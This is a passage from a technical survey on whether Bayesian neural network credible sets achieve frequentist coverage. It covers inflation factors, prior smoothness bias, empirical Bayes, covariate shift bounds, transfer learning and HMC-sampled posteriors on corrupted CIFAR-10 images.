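and treated both as having smoothness 1. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sample sizes and counted how often the 95% ball contained the true function. To stay close to common practice they trained dense networks by gradient descent and did not enforce near-orthogonality, so the experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions.

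| Sample size | $f_1$, no inflation | $f_1$, factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ | $f_1$, factor $\log n$ | $f_2$, no inflation | $f_2$, factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ | $f_2$, factor $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.0 | 0.834 | 0.934 |
| 5,000 | 0.0 | 0.896 | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.693 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.848 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.736 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.0 | 0.928 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

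The ordinary 95% ball had coverage 0.0 in all eight cases. For $f_2$ at $n=50{,}000$, the posterior mean was on average 75.7 units from the true function, 3.8 times the average credible radius of 19.7. Multiplying the radius by $\sqrt{\log n}$ (3.3) gives about 65, which is still too small, while multiplying it by $\log n$ (10.8) gives about 213, nearly three times the average distance.

More data made the mismatch worse. Between 1,000 and 50,000 observations, the error for $f_2$ fell by a factor of 2.9 and the radius of the credible ball by a factor of 4.6, so the ratio of error to radius rose from 2.4 to 3.8. For $f_1$ the ratio rose from 2.1 to 2.5. The radius alone would not have revealed the problem for $f_2$, because it shrank at a healthy speed compared with the factor of 3.7 that corresponds to the minimax rate.

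Measuring distance at the worst input instead of on average gave lower coverage. With the $\sqrt{\log n}$ factor, the bands contained $f_1$ in 1.5% of runs at $n=10{,}000$. The $\log n$ factor again brought coverage to about 95% or more for both functions.

I would not treat $\log n$ as a general remedy, because the evidence for it comes from two functions whose formulas the experimenters knew. A practitioner does not know $f_0$, so cannot directly check whether a given dataset needs a factor of 2, 4 or 10.

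### Bias against posterior spread

A simpler model shows how a credible set can be too small. Write the unknown function as a sum of fixed waves with coefficients $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, and suppose that each coefficient is observable with a little noise:

$$X_i=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}Z_i,\qquad Z_i\sim N(0,1).$$

Statisticians call this the Gaussian sequence model. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, use a version of it with the prior $\theta_i\sim N(0,\,i^{-1-2\alpha})$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the fine waves smaller and the function smoother. The posterior for each coefficient is again normal, with

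$$\text{mean}=\frac{n}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}\,X_i,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}.$$

For small $i$, the posterior mean follows the data. For large $i$, it is close to zero whatever the data, and the posterior variance is close to the tiny prior variance. If the true function's fine waves are larger than the prior allows for, the posterior mean omits them, and the variance stays small because it does not depend on this bias.

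Suppose the true coefficients are $\theta_i=i^{-1.5}$, the same size as those of the two test functions without their sine factors. The true function then has smoothness 1. At $n=10{,}000$, the formulas give the following distances.

| Prior smoothness $\alpha$ | Bias of posterior mean | Posterior spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (smoother than the truth) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.102 |
| 1 (matched) | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
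| 0.5 (rougher than the truth) | 0.007 | 0.125 | 0.089 |

With the smooth prior, the 95% credible ball has a radius of about 0.035 and the true function lies about 0.10 from its centre, so coverage is practically zero. More data does not help, because the bias shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$ while the spread shrinks faster, like $n^{-2/5}$. The rough prior gives a ball that nearly always contains the true function, but the error is 0.089, compared with 0.051 for the matched prior.

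Szabó and colleagues cite early negative results, including Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999), showing that credible sets for whole functions can have very poor or misleading coverage for many combinations of prior and truth. They also summarise later work which found, much as in the table, that coverage is typically good if the prior is rougher than the truth and can be zero otherwise. The textbook agreement between credible and confidence intervals fails here because there are infinitely many coefficients, and at any sample size some are too small to estimate but together large enough to affect coverage.

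Franssen and Szabó's simulations used the correct smoothness setting, so an overly smooth prior probably does not explain the missing coverage. The most likely source is bias from the basis, which came from a network trained on the first half of the data. Whatever that network failed to learn acts as bias in the second half. Their results do not separate this bias from other sources, such as nearly collinear basis functions.

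### Learning the smoothness from the data

Nobody knows the smoothness $\alpha$ of a real function, so it is natural to estimate it from the data. Empirical Bayes does this by picking the $\alpha$ that makes the observed data most probable. Earlier work had shown that the resulting posterior concentrates at close to the minimax rate for a wide range of smoothness levels. Szabó and colleagues prove that its credible sets nevertheless miss certain true functions with probability tending to one along a sequence of growing sample sizes, even when the sets are enlarged somewhat.

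These functions have gaps in their coefficients. Suppose $\theta_i=i^{-1.5}$ except that coefficients 20 to 99 are zero. With a million observations, the noise in each coefficient has standard deviation 0.001, which is also the size of $\theta_{100}$, so the data are informative about roughly the first hundred coefficients. The first 19 estimates are clearly nonzero, and the next 80 are indistinguishable from zero. The procedure therefore picks a large $\alpha$, as it would for a very smooth function, and reports a ball too narrow to account for the coefficients from the hundredth on. In the theorem the gaps recur and grow longer, so the failure recurs at larger and larger $n$. At those sample sizes the error of the posterior mean still has the minimax order, but the posterior spread has a strictly smaller order.

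The polished tail condition rules out such functions. It requires constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho\ge2$ such that

$$\sum_{i\ge N}\theta_i^2\ \le\ L_0\sum_{i=N}^{\rho N}\theta_i^2\qquad\text{for every } N\ge N_0 .$$

The condition requires each block of coefficients to account for at least a fixed share of the tail that starts with it. The sequence $i^{-1.5}$ satisfies it with $\rho=2$ and $L_0=2$. The sequence with the gap violates it at $N=20$, because the coefficients from 20 to 40 are all zero but some later ones are not. Szabó and colleagues prove that a ball inflated by a constant factor, which is far smaller than $\log^3 n$ for large $n$, has coverage tending to one for all functions that satisfy the condition with given constants.

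Szabó and colleagues defend the condition with three arguments that the functions it excludes are rare: they form a negligible set in a suitable topology, removing them barely makes estimation easier, and every prior in the family gives them probability zero. The last argument will persuade only someone who already believes the prior. No finite dataset can verify the condition, because it concerns coefficients that the noise hides. Other methods can't avoid the problem either, since Low (1997), which Szabó and colleagues cite, shows that in general no confidence set, Bayesian or otherwise, can cover functions of many smoothness levels and also have the optimal size at each level. Franssen and Szabó avoid this limit by assuming that $\beta$ is known.

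### Averages and other summaries

Credible intervals for a single number derived from the function can have much better coverage. Bernstein–von Mises theorems state that, as data accumulate, the posterior for such a number becomes approximately normal, with the same centre and variance as an efficient estimator. A 95% credible interval then has coverage close to 95% without inflation.

Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, prove two results of this type for the sparse networks of the 2018 theorem, modified slightly so that the output connects to every unit in the last hidden layer. One concerns the average of $f$ over the training inputs, $\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i)$. With noise variance 1, its posterior standard deviation approaches $1/\sqrt n$, so at 10,000 observations the 95% interval extends about 0.02 on either side. The proof is short because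 changing the network's final intercept shifts the whole function, and so its average, without changing its shape.

In the limit, this interval is the sample mean of the outputs plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt n$, which can be computed without a network. The theorem is reassuring because the bias in the function as a whole does not spoil the average. But the theorem does not automatically extend to weighted averages, such as an average over a different input distribution. Those need an extra condition on how well random network features can approximate the weights, and Wang and Ročková note that general conditions for this are not yet clear.

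The other result covers the average squared value, $\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i)^2$. Its error includes the term $\|f-f_0\|_n^2$, which must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. That happens only if the smoothness exceeds half the number of inputs, so a function of ten variables would need smoothness above 5. Both results still hold when the smoothness is unknown, but Wang and Ročková leave results for the whole function to future work.

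They also describe a paper by Liu (2019) that studies a Bernstein–von Mises result for the gradient of a Bayesian deep ReLU network. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to each input, and Liu uses its credible intervals to select the variables that matter. A finding that some input has an effect can therefore have theoretical support even if the credible ball for the function has none.

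### Coverage from the spread of the weights

Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, call coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks a longstanding open problem and approach it differently. Their paper is mainly about a sampling algorithm that uses small batches of data, but the coverage result also applies to the posterior computed from the full dataset. For networks with one hidden layer, they first show that the ordinary credible ball has a diameter of the minimax order, but they do not show that it covers $f_0$.

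The ball that does cover has as its radius the distance from a fixed point in weight space that captures 95% of the posterior over weights, converted into a distance between functions and multiplied by $\log n$. As $n$ grows, this ball contains $f_0$ with probability at least 95%. The argument needs a distance between weights because a small change in the weights implies a small change in the function, but very different weights can give the same function.

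For the same reason, the guaranteed ball may be too large to use. With two inputs, smoothness 1, 10,000 observations and free constants set to 1, the theorem's network has 100 hidden units and 401 weights. The distance sums the differences in all the weights. If they differ from the fixed point by 0.1 on average, the sum is about 40, and the factor $\log n$ raises it to about 370, which again exceeds any possible distance between functions bounded by 1. The theorem bounds the size of the ordinary ball and the coverage of the inflated one, but doesn't establish whether a single ball can have both properties. For deeper networks, Bieringer and colleagues prove only concentration rates.

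Their theorem also requires a network slightly larger than the one that minimises the error bound. The extra size makes the posterior wide enough to outweigh the bias, as the rough prior does in the sequence model.

### When the model is wrong

The results so far assume that the networks can approximate $f_0$ to any accuracy and that the noise has the stated form. If the model does not contain the truth, the posterior usually concentrates around the closest function in the model, and its credible sets shrink around that function. Wang and Ročková remark that when their smoothness conditions fail, the posterior may still become normal, but uncertainty statements based on its credible sets would be problematic.

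Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how more data can make a credible interval less trustworthy. Suppose $f_0(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.3. The closest line is $x-1/6$, which is wrong by 0.167 at $x=0$. With a flat prior on the line's two coefficients, the posterior standard deviation there is about $0.6/\sqrt n$. At 25 observations it is 0.12, and a 95% interval centred on the closest line still includes the true value. At 10,000 observations it is 0.006, and the interval excludes the true value, which is 28 standard deviations from its centre.

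A wrong noise level makes credible sets the wrong width even if the model contains $f_0$. If the user assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and the true value is 0.6, credible intervals for an average are half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 67% of the time. Bieringer and colleagues have an example where the assumed noise is too large, although they do not present it as one. They fitted a linear model with two coefficients to 200 points, and every credible set covered the truth in all 100 repetitions without being inflated. Their setting for the full-data sampler corresponds to an assumed noise variance of 0.5, but they generated the data with variance 0.01. This makes the credible sets about seven times too wide, which can by itself explain the perfect coverage.

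### Calibration on the training distribution

Concentration does imply something about calibration, provided that new inputs come from the training distribution $P_X$. Take a problem with two classes. Let $p_0(x)$ be the true probability of class 1 at input $x$ and $\hat p(x)$ the predicted probability, averaged over the posterior. The calibration error is the average gap between the prediction and the frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive the same prediction:

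$$\mathrm{CE}=E\,\Big|\,P\big(Y=1\mid\hat p(X)\big)-\hat p(X)\Big| .$$

The frequency in this formula equals the average of $p_0$ over those inputs, so

$$\mathrm{CE}=E\,\Big|\,E\big[p_0(X)-\hat p(X)\mid \hat p(X)\big]\Big|\ \le\ E\,\big|p_0(X)-\hat p(X)\big| .$$

The inequality holds because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a group, but their sum cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values. The right-hand side is the mean absolute error of the predicted probability, which is at most the root-mean-square error. If the posterior for the class probability concentrates in a distance averaged over $P_X$, this error tends to zero, and so does the calibration error. The same argument bounds the binned ECE, apart from the sampling error of a finite test set.

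The bound can be loose. If a classifier predicts 0.70 everywhere, and the true probability is 0.65 on half the inputs and 0.75 on the other half, the mean absolute error is 0.05 but the calibration error is zero. The derivation also doesn't use the width of the posterior. An ordinary network with the same small error has the same guarantee, so good calibration on the training distribution is no evidence that a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty is right. At realistic sample sizes, the concentration bounds are often too large to limit the error at all, and then the guarantee doesn't limit the calibration error either.

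Intervals for the next measurement tolerate small errors in the function for a similar reason. Suppose the noise is normal with known standard deviation $\sigma$, the interval is $\hat f(x)\pm1.96\sigma$, and $\hat f(x)$ is wrong by $\delta\sigma$. The coverage at $x$ is

$$\Phi(1.96-\delta)-\Phi(-1.96-\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With no error this is 95%. An error of 0.3 noise standard deviations leaves about 94%, an error of 1 leaves 83%, and an error of 3 leaves about 15%. For small errors the loss is roughly $0.115\,\delta^2$, so an average squared error, the quantity that the theorems bound, is enough to control the average loss.

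This is why a credible set can fail completely while the predictions look fine. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma=0.3$ and the estimate of $f_0(x)$ is off by 0.09. The interval for the next measurement still has 94% coverage, because the noise is several times larger than the error. But a credible interval for $f_0(x)$ that extends only 0.03 on either side of the estimate misses the true value. A user who checks the measurement intervals against held-out data will find almost nothing wrong.

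The average also does not show where the errors are. A root-mean-square error of 0.3 noise standard deviations can come from an error of 0.3 at every input, or from an error of 3 on 1% of inputs and none elsewhere. Average coverage is about 94% in both cases. In the second case, the intervals in that 1% contain the next measurement only 15% of the time. A test set drawn from $P_X$ would contain few such inputs.

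## What happens to the guarantee when the inputs change

If a posterior's errors are concentrated in a small region of input space, its average error can be small on the training distribution but large on a test distribution that favours that region. Within the support of the training distribution, the ratio of test density to training density limits how much the average error can grow. The training data don't limit the error outside that support, where the prior determines the posterior's predictions.

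### Shifts inside the support

Let $p$ be the density of the training inputs and $q$ that of the test inputs, and suppose that the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ never exceeds $B$. For any function $f$,

$$\int (f-f_0)^2\,q\,dx=\int (f-f_0)^2\,\frac{q}{p}\,p\,dx\ \le\ B\int (f-f_0)^2\,p\,dx .$$

The inequality holds for any $f$, so it applies to every draw from a posterior as well as to a single estimate. If nearly all posterior probability is on functions within $\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$ on average over the training inputs, then nearly all of it is on functions within $\sqrt B\,\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$ on average over the test inputs. The concentration rate stays the same, but the radius is larger. For example, if the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the test density is $2x$, then $B=2$ and the radius grows by 41%.

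Offsetting that factor can take much more data. With two input variables and $\alpha=1$, the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, so the user needs $B^2$ times as much data, which is 4 times as much for $B=2$ and 10,000 times as much for $B=100$.

The calibration bound carries over too, because it depends on the error of the predicted probabilities. If their root-mean-square error over the training distribution is $e$, the calibration error under the test distribution is at most $\sqrt B\,e$. With $e=0.02$ and $B=4$, the calibration error is at most 0.04.

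Good measured calibration alone does not carry over in this way. The camera classifier described earlier had an ECE of zero on equal numbers of day and night images but 0.1 on night images, although $B$ was only 2. Similarly, if a method's intervals miss the truth at 5% of training inputs, they can miss it at up to $5B$% of test inputs, which is all of them when $B=20$.

The inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the root-mean-square error over the training distribution is 0.05. The error could then be 1 on a region with 0.25% of the training probability and zero elsewhere, since $0.0025\times1^2=0.05^2$. If the test inputs follow the training density restricted to that region, then $B=1/0.0025=400$, and the bound, $\sqrt{400}\times0.05=1$, equals the actual test error. A held-out set of 1,000 inputs drawn from the training distribution would contain only two or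 three from the region on average.

Density ratios easily become large when there are many inputs. With ten independent inputs, each uniform on $[0,1]$ in training and with density $2x$ in testing, $B$ is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ and the radius grows 32-fold. If the mean of a normal input shifts from 0 to 0.5 while its variance stays at 1, the ratio is $e^{x/2-1/8}$, which has no upper bound.

An unbounded ratio weakens the guarantee without necessarily destroying it. If $f$ and $f_0$ stay between $-1$ and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

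$$\int (f-f_0)^2\,q\,dx\ \le\ 2\Big(\int \frac{q^2}{p}\,dx\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\int (f-f_0)^2\,p\,dx\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For the shifted normal distribution, the first integral is $e^{1/4}$, about 1.28. If the training distance is 0.05, the test distance is at most 0.34. The bound on the test distance shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$ instead of $\varepsilon_n$, so the posterior still concentrates, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

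### From training points to the training distribution

These inequalities start from an average over the training distribution, but Polson and Ročková's theorem averages over the training points. *Adaptive Bayesian procedures using random series priors* (2014), which builds priors from sums of basis functions, also measures distance over the training points when it treats the inputs as fixed.

For a function chosen in advance, the two averages are close by the law of large numbers. But a posterior depends on the data, so a proof has to bound the difference between the averages for all plausible functions in the model at once. The 2018 theorem needs this extra step before the density-ratio argument applies. The theorems of Castillo and Egels and of Lee and colleagues already use the distance over the training distribution, so the argument applies to them directly.

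### Sharper rates for estimators

The density-ratio bound allows errors to concentrate anywhere. If the functions cannot change abruptly, data from neighbouring regions limit the error, and statisticians have used this to derive sharper rates. Most of their results are about estimators, which are single fitted functions, and do not automatically apply to posteriors. *Equivalence of Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions and Bayes Estimators* (2020) describes the easier direction, from posteriors to estimators, in which the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half the posterior probability can have the same rate as the posterior. Limits on what any estimator can achieve therefore apply to posteriors too. The paper proves a converse, under mild conditions, for regression with random inputs and Gaussian process priors, but not for neural networks.

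Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, study a single input on $[0,1]$ and fit the function by least squares among those with slope at most 1. Their bound on the error at $x$ is a constant $K$ times $t_n(x)$, the solution of

$$t_n(x)^2\,P\big([x-t_n(x),\,x+t_n(x)]\big)=\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

The formula balances two errors. Within a window of half-width $t$, the true function changes by at most $t$ from its value at the centre. The average noise in the window has a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the number of points there. A wider window reduces the average noise but allows the function to change more. If the density is smooth enough and not too small, balancing the two errors gives a total error of order $(\log n/(n\,p(x)))^{1/3}$, so $n\,p(x)$ acts as a local sample size.

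Suppose 10,000 training inputs have density 1.9 on the left half of the interval and 0.1 on the right half. Then $t_n(x)$ is 0.062 well inside the left half and 0.166 well inside the right half. If the error equals these values throughout each half, the root-mean-square error over the training distribution is about 0.071. For test inputs uniform on the right half, $B=20$, so the general bound would be 0.32, nearly twice the local figure. These figures are calculated with $K=1$, but the proof's constant grows with the contrast between dense and sparse regions, and Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov did not try to optimise it.

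Their result requires the doubling condition instead of a bound on the density ratio. Under this condition, doubling the width of a small interval cannot multiply its training probability by more than a fixed factor. The condition allows training density $2x$ on $[0,1]$ with uniform test inputs, although the ratio $1/(2x)$ is unbounded near zero. In this example, the squared error is still of order $n^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it would be without a shift. If the training density were proportional to $x^3$, so that far fewer points lay near zero, the guaranteed rate would slow to $n^{-1/2}$. If the density were zero on half the interval, the condition would fail and no estimator could be consistent on that half.

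Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, extends the analysis to several inputs and to distributions with unbounded support. In place of the largest density ratio, the theory uses the transfer function

$$\mathcal T(\gamma)=E_{X\sim q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big],$$

which becomes large when many test inputs fall where training data are rare. Let $\gamma^*$ be the point beyond which this average is infinite. For functions with smoothness $\beta\le1$ and $d$ inputs, the squared error from training data alone shrinks roughly like $n$ to the power $-\min(\gamma^*,\,2\beta/(2\beta+d))$. The density ratio can be unbounded, but the probability of a small ball around any point must be roughly proportional to the density there. Exponential distributions meet this condition and normal distributions do not.

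The rows below use one input, $\beta=1$, training density $e^{-x}$ and test density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$. The transfer function is then finite exactly when $\gamma<\lambda$. The average training input is 1, and the density ratio is unbounded in every row.

| $\lambda$ | Average test input | Power of $n$ in the squared error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $-2/3$ (no loss) | 8 times as much |
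| 0.5 | 2 | $-1/2$ | 16 times as much |
| 0.2 | 5 | $-1/5$ | 1,024 times as much |

The figures ignore logarithmic factors. A nearest-neighbour estimator that uses more or fewer neighbours depending on the local density reaches these rates. Zamolodtchikov also proves that no estimator can converge substantially faster in the worst case over distributions with the same indices. This limit applies to Bayesian neural networks too, but the theory does not show that they reach these rates.

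In some applications a density ratio does not exist even though training data surround every test input. Suppose the training inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube and the test inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface inside it. The surface has zero probability under the training distribution, so two functions that differ only there are at distance zero in the concentration theorems. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, analyse test inputs on or near such a surface. They combine $n_P$ training observations with $n_Q$ labelled observations from the test distribution, fit polynomials locally, and find an effective sample size of

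$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n_P^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+D)}+n_Q,$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the cube and $d$ that of the surface. For $D=10$, $d=2$ and $\beta=1$, a million training observations are worth about 100 labelled test observations, with constants ignored. Without any labelled test data, the rate is the usual one for ten inputs, so the missing density ratio does no harm to the rate.

The phase transition in the paper's title concerns test inputs at a distance $\rho$ from the surface. The rate depends on $\rho$ only above a threshold of order $n_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. With 100 labelled test observations added to the million in the example, the threshold is about 0.27. The theory requires a positive and smoothly varying training density near the test point, and it covers local polynomial estimators, not posteriors.

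*Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) bounds the expected excess error of a deep network fitted with a complexity penalty by roughly $\varphi(n)^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, where $s$ is the smoothness and $\varphi(n)$ replaces the sample size. This too is a guarantee for one fitted network and gives no credible set.

### Outside the support

Wang and colleagues observe that when training and test supports are disjoint, nonparametric estimators gain little or nothing from the training data, because they rely on nearby points. A Bayesian posterior still makes predictions there, and Bayes' rule shows where they come from. Split a function $f$ into $g$, its values on the training support, and $h$, its values elsewhere. The likelihood depends only on $g$, so

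$$\pi(g,h\mid D)=\pi(g\mid D)\,\pi(h\mid g).$$

The second factor comes entirely from the prior, so no amount of data could distinguish the two earlier functions, which agree up to $x=1$ and differ beyond it. Even when the data have determined $g$ exactly, the posterior for $h$ is the prior for $h$ given $g$.

If the prior allows only straight lines in one variable, knowing the function on the training region, $g$, fixes its values elsewhere, $h$. The posterior then extrapolates with certainty, even if the true function is not a line. If the prior makes $g$ and $h$ independent, the posterior for $h$ is the same as its prior. Priors over network weights usually make the two somewhat dependent, so the choice of prior determines how quickly the error bars widen away from the data.

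A linear model with two weights makes the consequences for coverage explicit. The output is

$$Y=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\varepsilon,$$

with standard normal noise and independent standard normal priors on both weights. The user has 100 training points, all with $x_1=\pm1$ and $x_2=0$. Since $\theta_2x_2$ is zero at every training point, the data have no bearing on $\theta_2$. The posterior is

$$\theta_1\mid D\sim N\Big(\frac{\sum_i x_{i1}Y_i}{101},\ \frac{1}{101}\Big),\qquad \theta_2\mid D\sim N(0,1).$$

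At the test input $(1,1)$, the function equals $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Its posterior variance is $1+1/101$, so the 95% credible interval has half-width $1.96\sqrt{1+1/101}$, or about 1.97. With a million training points of the same kind, the half-width would only shrink to about 1.96.

The interval is centred close to the true $\theta_1$, so its coverage depends almost entirely on $\theta_2$. The interval contains the true value in practically every repeated dataset if $\theta_2=0.5$, but almost never if $\theta_2=3$, because the true value then lies about ten standard errors beyond the interval's end. Coverage is exactly 95% only when averaged over draws of both weights from their priors.

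The error bar here is wide, as one would hope for an input unlike the training data, but its width comes from the prior alone. Reducing the prior standard deviation of $\theta_2$ from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the half-width to 0.28 and lowers coverage at $\theta_2=0.5$ from nearly 100% to about 1%. The two priors give identical predictions at every training input and assign the same probability to the data, so neither held-out data from the training distribution nor Bayesian model comparison can show which prior is better. Similarly, the training data do not constrain a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image.

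Limits on slope give some protection close to the support. If neither $f_0$ nor any posterior draw has a slope above 1, an error of 0.05 at the edge of the support can grow to at most 0.25 at a distance of 0.1 beyond it. The 2018 theorem with $\alpha=1$ limits the slope of $f_0$ but not, in any comparable way, the slopes of the networks, so users would have to add that restriction. Even then, the bound grows with distance and soon becomes too large to be useful.

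*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior on the weights depend on the training inputs and the new test input, so the posterior can change when the test input is unusual. Since inputs from the shifted distribution are typically unavailable during training, the method simulates shifts by subsampling the training data. The model can learn from these subsamples how its uncertainty should change under shifts among inputs it has seen. But every subsample lies inside the training support, so the prior's behaviour outside it remains an assumption.

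### Misspecified models under shift

Covariate shift affects a model that contains the truth differently from one that does not. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation of the difference. Suppose some setting $\theta^*$ gives the true distribution of the output at every input. At each $x$, the expected log-likelihood of $\theta^*$ exceeds that of any other $\theta$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

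where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over inputs cannot make this difference negative, so $\theta^*$ is a best setting under every input distribution. It need not be the only one: in the two-weight example, every value of $\theta_2$ fits the training distribution equally well.

If no parameter setting is right at every input, the best one is a compromise that gives more weight to inputs where the training density is higher. Tian credits the initial analysis to Shimodaira's (2000) *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to $x^2$ with normal noise, the posterior concentrates around $x-1/6$ when the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and around $1.5x-0.54$ when they are uniform on $[0.5,1]$. On $[0.5,1]$, the root-mean-square error is 0.075 for the first line and 0.019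 for the second.

More data from the full interval make the posterior more certain of the first line, even if all test inputs fall in the upper half. The density-ratio inequality still holds with $B=2$, but the training error that $B$ multiplies no longer goes to zero. In the concentration theorems, that error goes to zero only because the networks grow with the sample.

Shimodaira's remedy weights the log-likelihood. Each training point receives the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, so the average loss matches the test distribution. In the line example, points in the upper half get weight 2 and the rest get weight 0, which moves the limit to the better line but leaves half the data unused. In the earlier example with $B=400$, only about 25 of 10,000 training points would have any weight. Weighting can't help with test inputs outside the training support, because there are no training points there to weight.

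### When the relation itself changes

All the bounds so far assume that $f_0$ is the same function in training and in use. If the training data follow $g_0$ and the test data follow $f_0$, a network that treats the two functions as the same concentrates around $g_0$. Its credible sets shrink while its error in estimating $f_0$ approaches the fixed distance between $g_0$ and $f_0$.

A Bayesian model can allow for a change by giving the two functions a joint prior. Guo (2026) analyses such a model in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*. Offline Q-learning is a method for learning decisions by estimating the long-run value of each action from a fixed set of recorded data. The relevant result concerns the posterior in a simpler setting, where the user observes the coefficients of related functions with normal noise.

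Take one coefficient from the training function and the matching one from the test function. Give each a prior variance of 1 and let their prior correlation be $\varrho$. Even if the training coefficient is known exactly, the variance of the test coefficient is $1-\varrho^2$. With test data of precision $\tau_0$ (one over the noise variance), it becomes

$$\Big(\tau_0+\frac{1}{1-\varrho^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

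For $\varrho=0.9$ and no test data, the variance is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Unlimited training data then give as much information about the test coefficient as roughly 4.3 direct observations of it with unit noise. Guo proves that the precision of the test data determines the concentration rate for the whole function in this setting when the correlations are bounded away from perfect. Extra training data can improve the constants but not the rate.

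The exception is a prior under which the training and test functions are known multiples of one shared function. The precision from training and test data then adds up, so training data alone can make the posterior concentrate. Ordinary covariate shift, in which $f_0=g_0$, is one such case, although test inputs may still fall outside the support of the training inputs. The theorem covers Gaussian processes, not neural networks, but the obstacle is general. Uncertainty about how the relation between inputs and outputs has changed remains until someone observes outputs under the new relation.

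Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for estimators. They assume that the two functions differ by a polynomial plus a remainder of average size at most $\epsilon$, and that both input densities stay between positive constants. With unlimited training data and $n_Q$ labelled test observations, the best worst-case squared error is of order

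$$\min(\epsilon,\,r)\,r+\frac1{n_Q},\qquad r=n_Q^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the test function. For two inputs, $\beta=1$, $n_Q=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 0.042 with constants set to 1, compared with 0.1 from the test data alone. The training data help considerably but cannot bring the error to zero while $n_Q$ stays fixed. As $n_Q$ grows with the two functions held fixed, their advantage in the rate disappears unless $\epsilon=0$.

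Comparing training and test inputs will not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Guo makes the same point about a standard measure of the discrepancy between input distributions, since the inputs can match while the relation to be learned differs. To detect such a change, a user needs at least some labelled outputs from the new setting.

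## Closely sampled posteriors on corrupted images

Two studies from 2021 made it much harder to blame a poor approximation of the posterior when a Bayesian neural network fails on unfamiliar inputs. Both sampled the posteriors of image classifiers with full-batch HMC, which computes each gradient on the whole training set instead of a small random part of it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that the sampled posterior beat ordinary training on clean images but did badly on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain.

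### How close the samples came to the posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each HMC path took 70,248 small steps, with a new gradient at every step. Wang and Aitchison (2022) later reused the samples and report in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* that each one took an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. In total, the sampling took more than 60 million passes over the training data, whereas Izmailov and colleagues trained their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 300 passes.

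To check convergence, the ResNet-20 study compared separate chains using a standard diagnostic, which for long chains is approximately

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1+\frac{\text{variance of the chain means}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}}.$$

Suppose the predicted probability of a label has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of two chains. If the chain means are 0.70 and 0.74, $\hat R$ is about 1.04. If they are 0.60 and 0.80, it is 1.73, and the chains are clearly sampling different distributions. On the CIFAR-10 test images, about 91% of predicted probabilities had $\hat R$ below 1.1. $\hat R$ was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues acknowledged that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space. Two chains chose the same label for 94% of clean images and 86% of corrupted ones.

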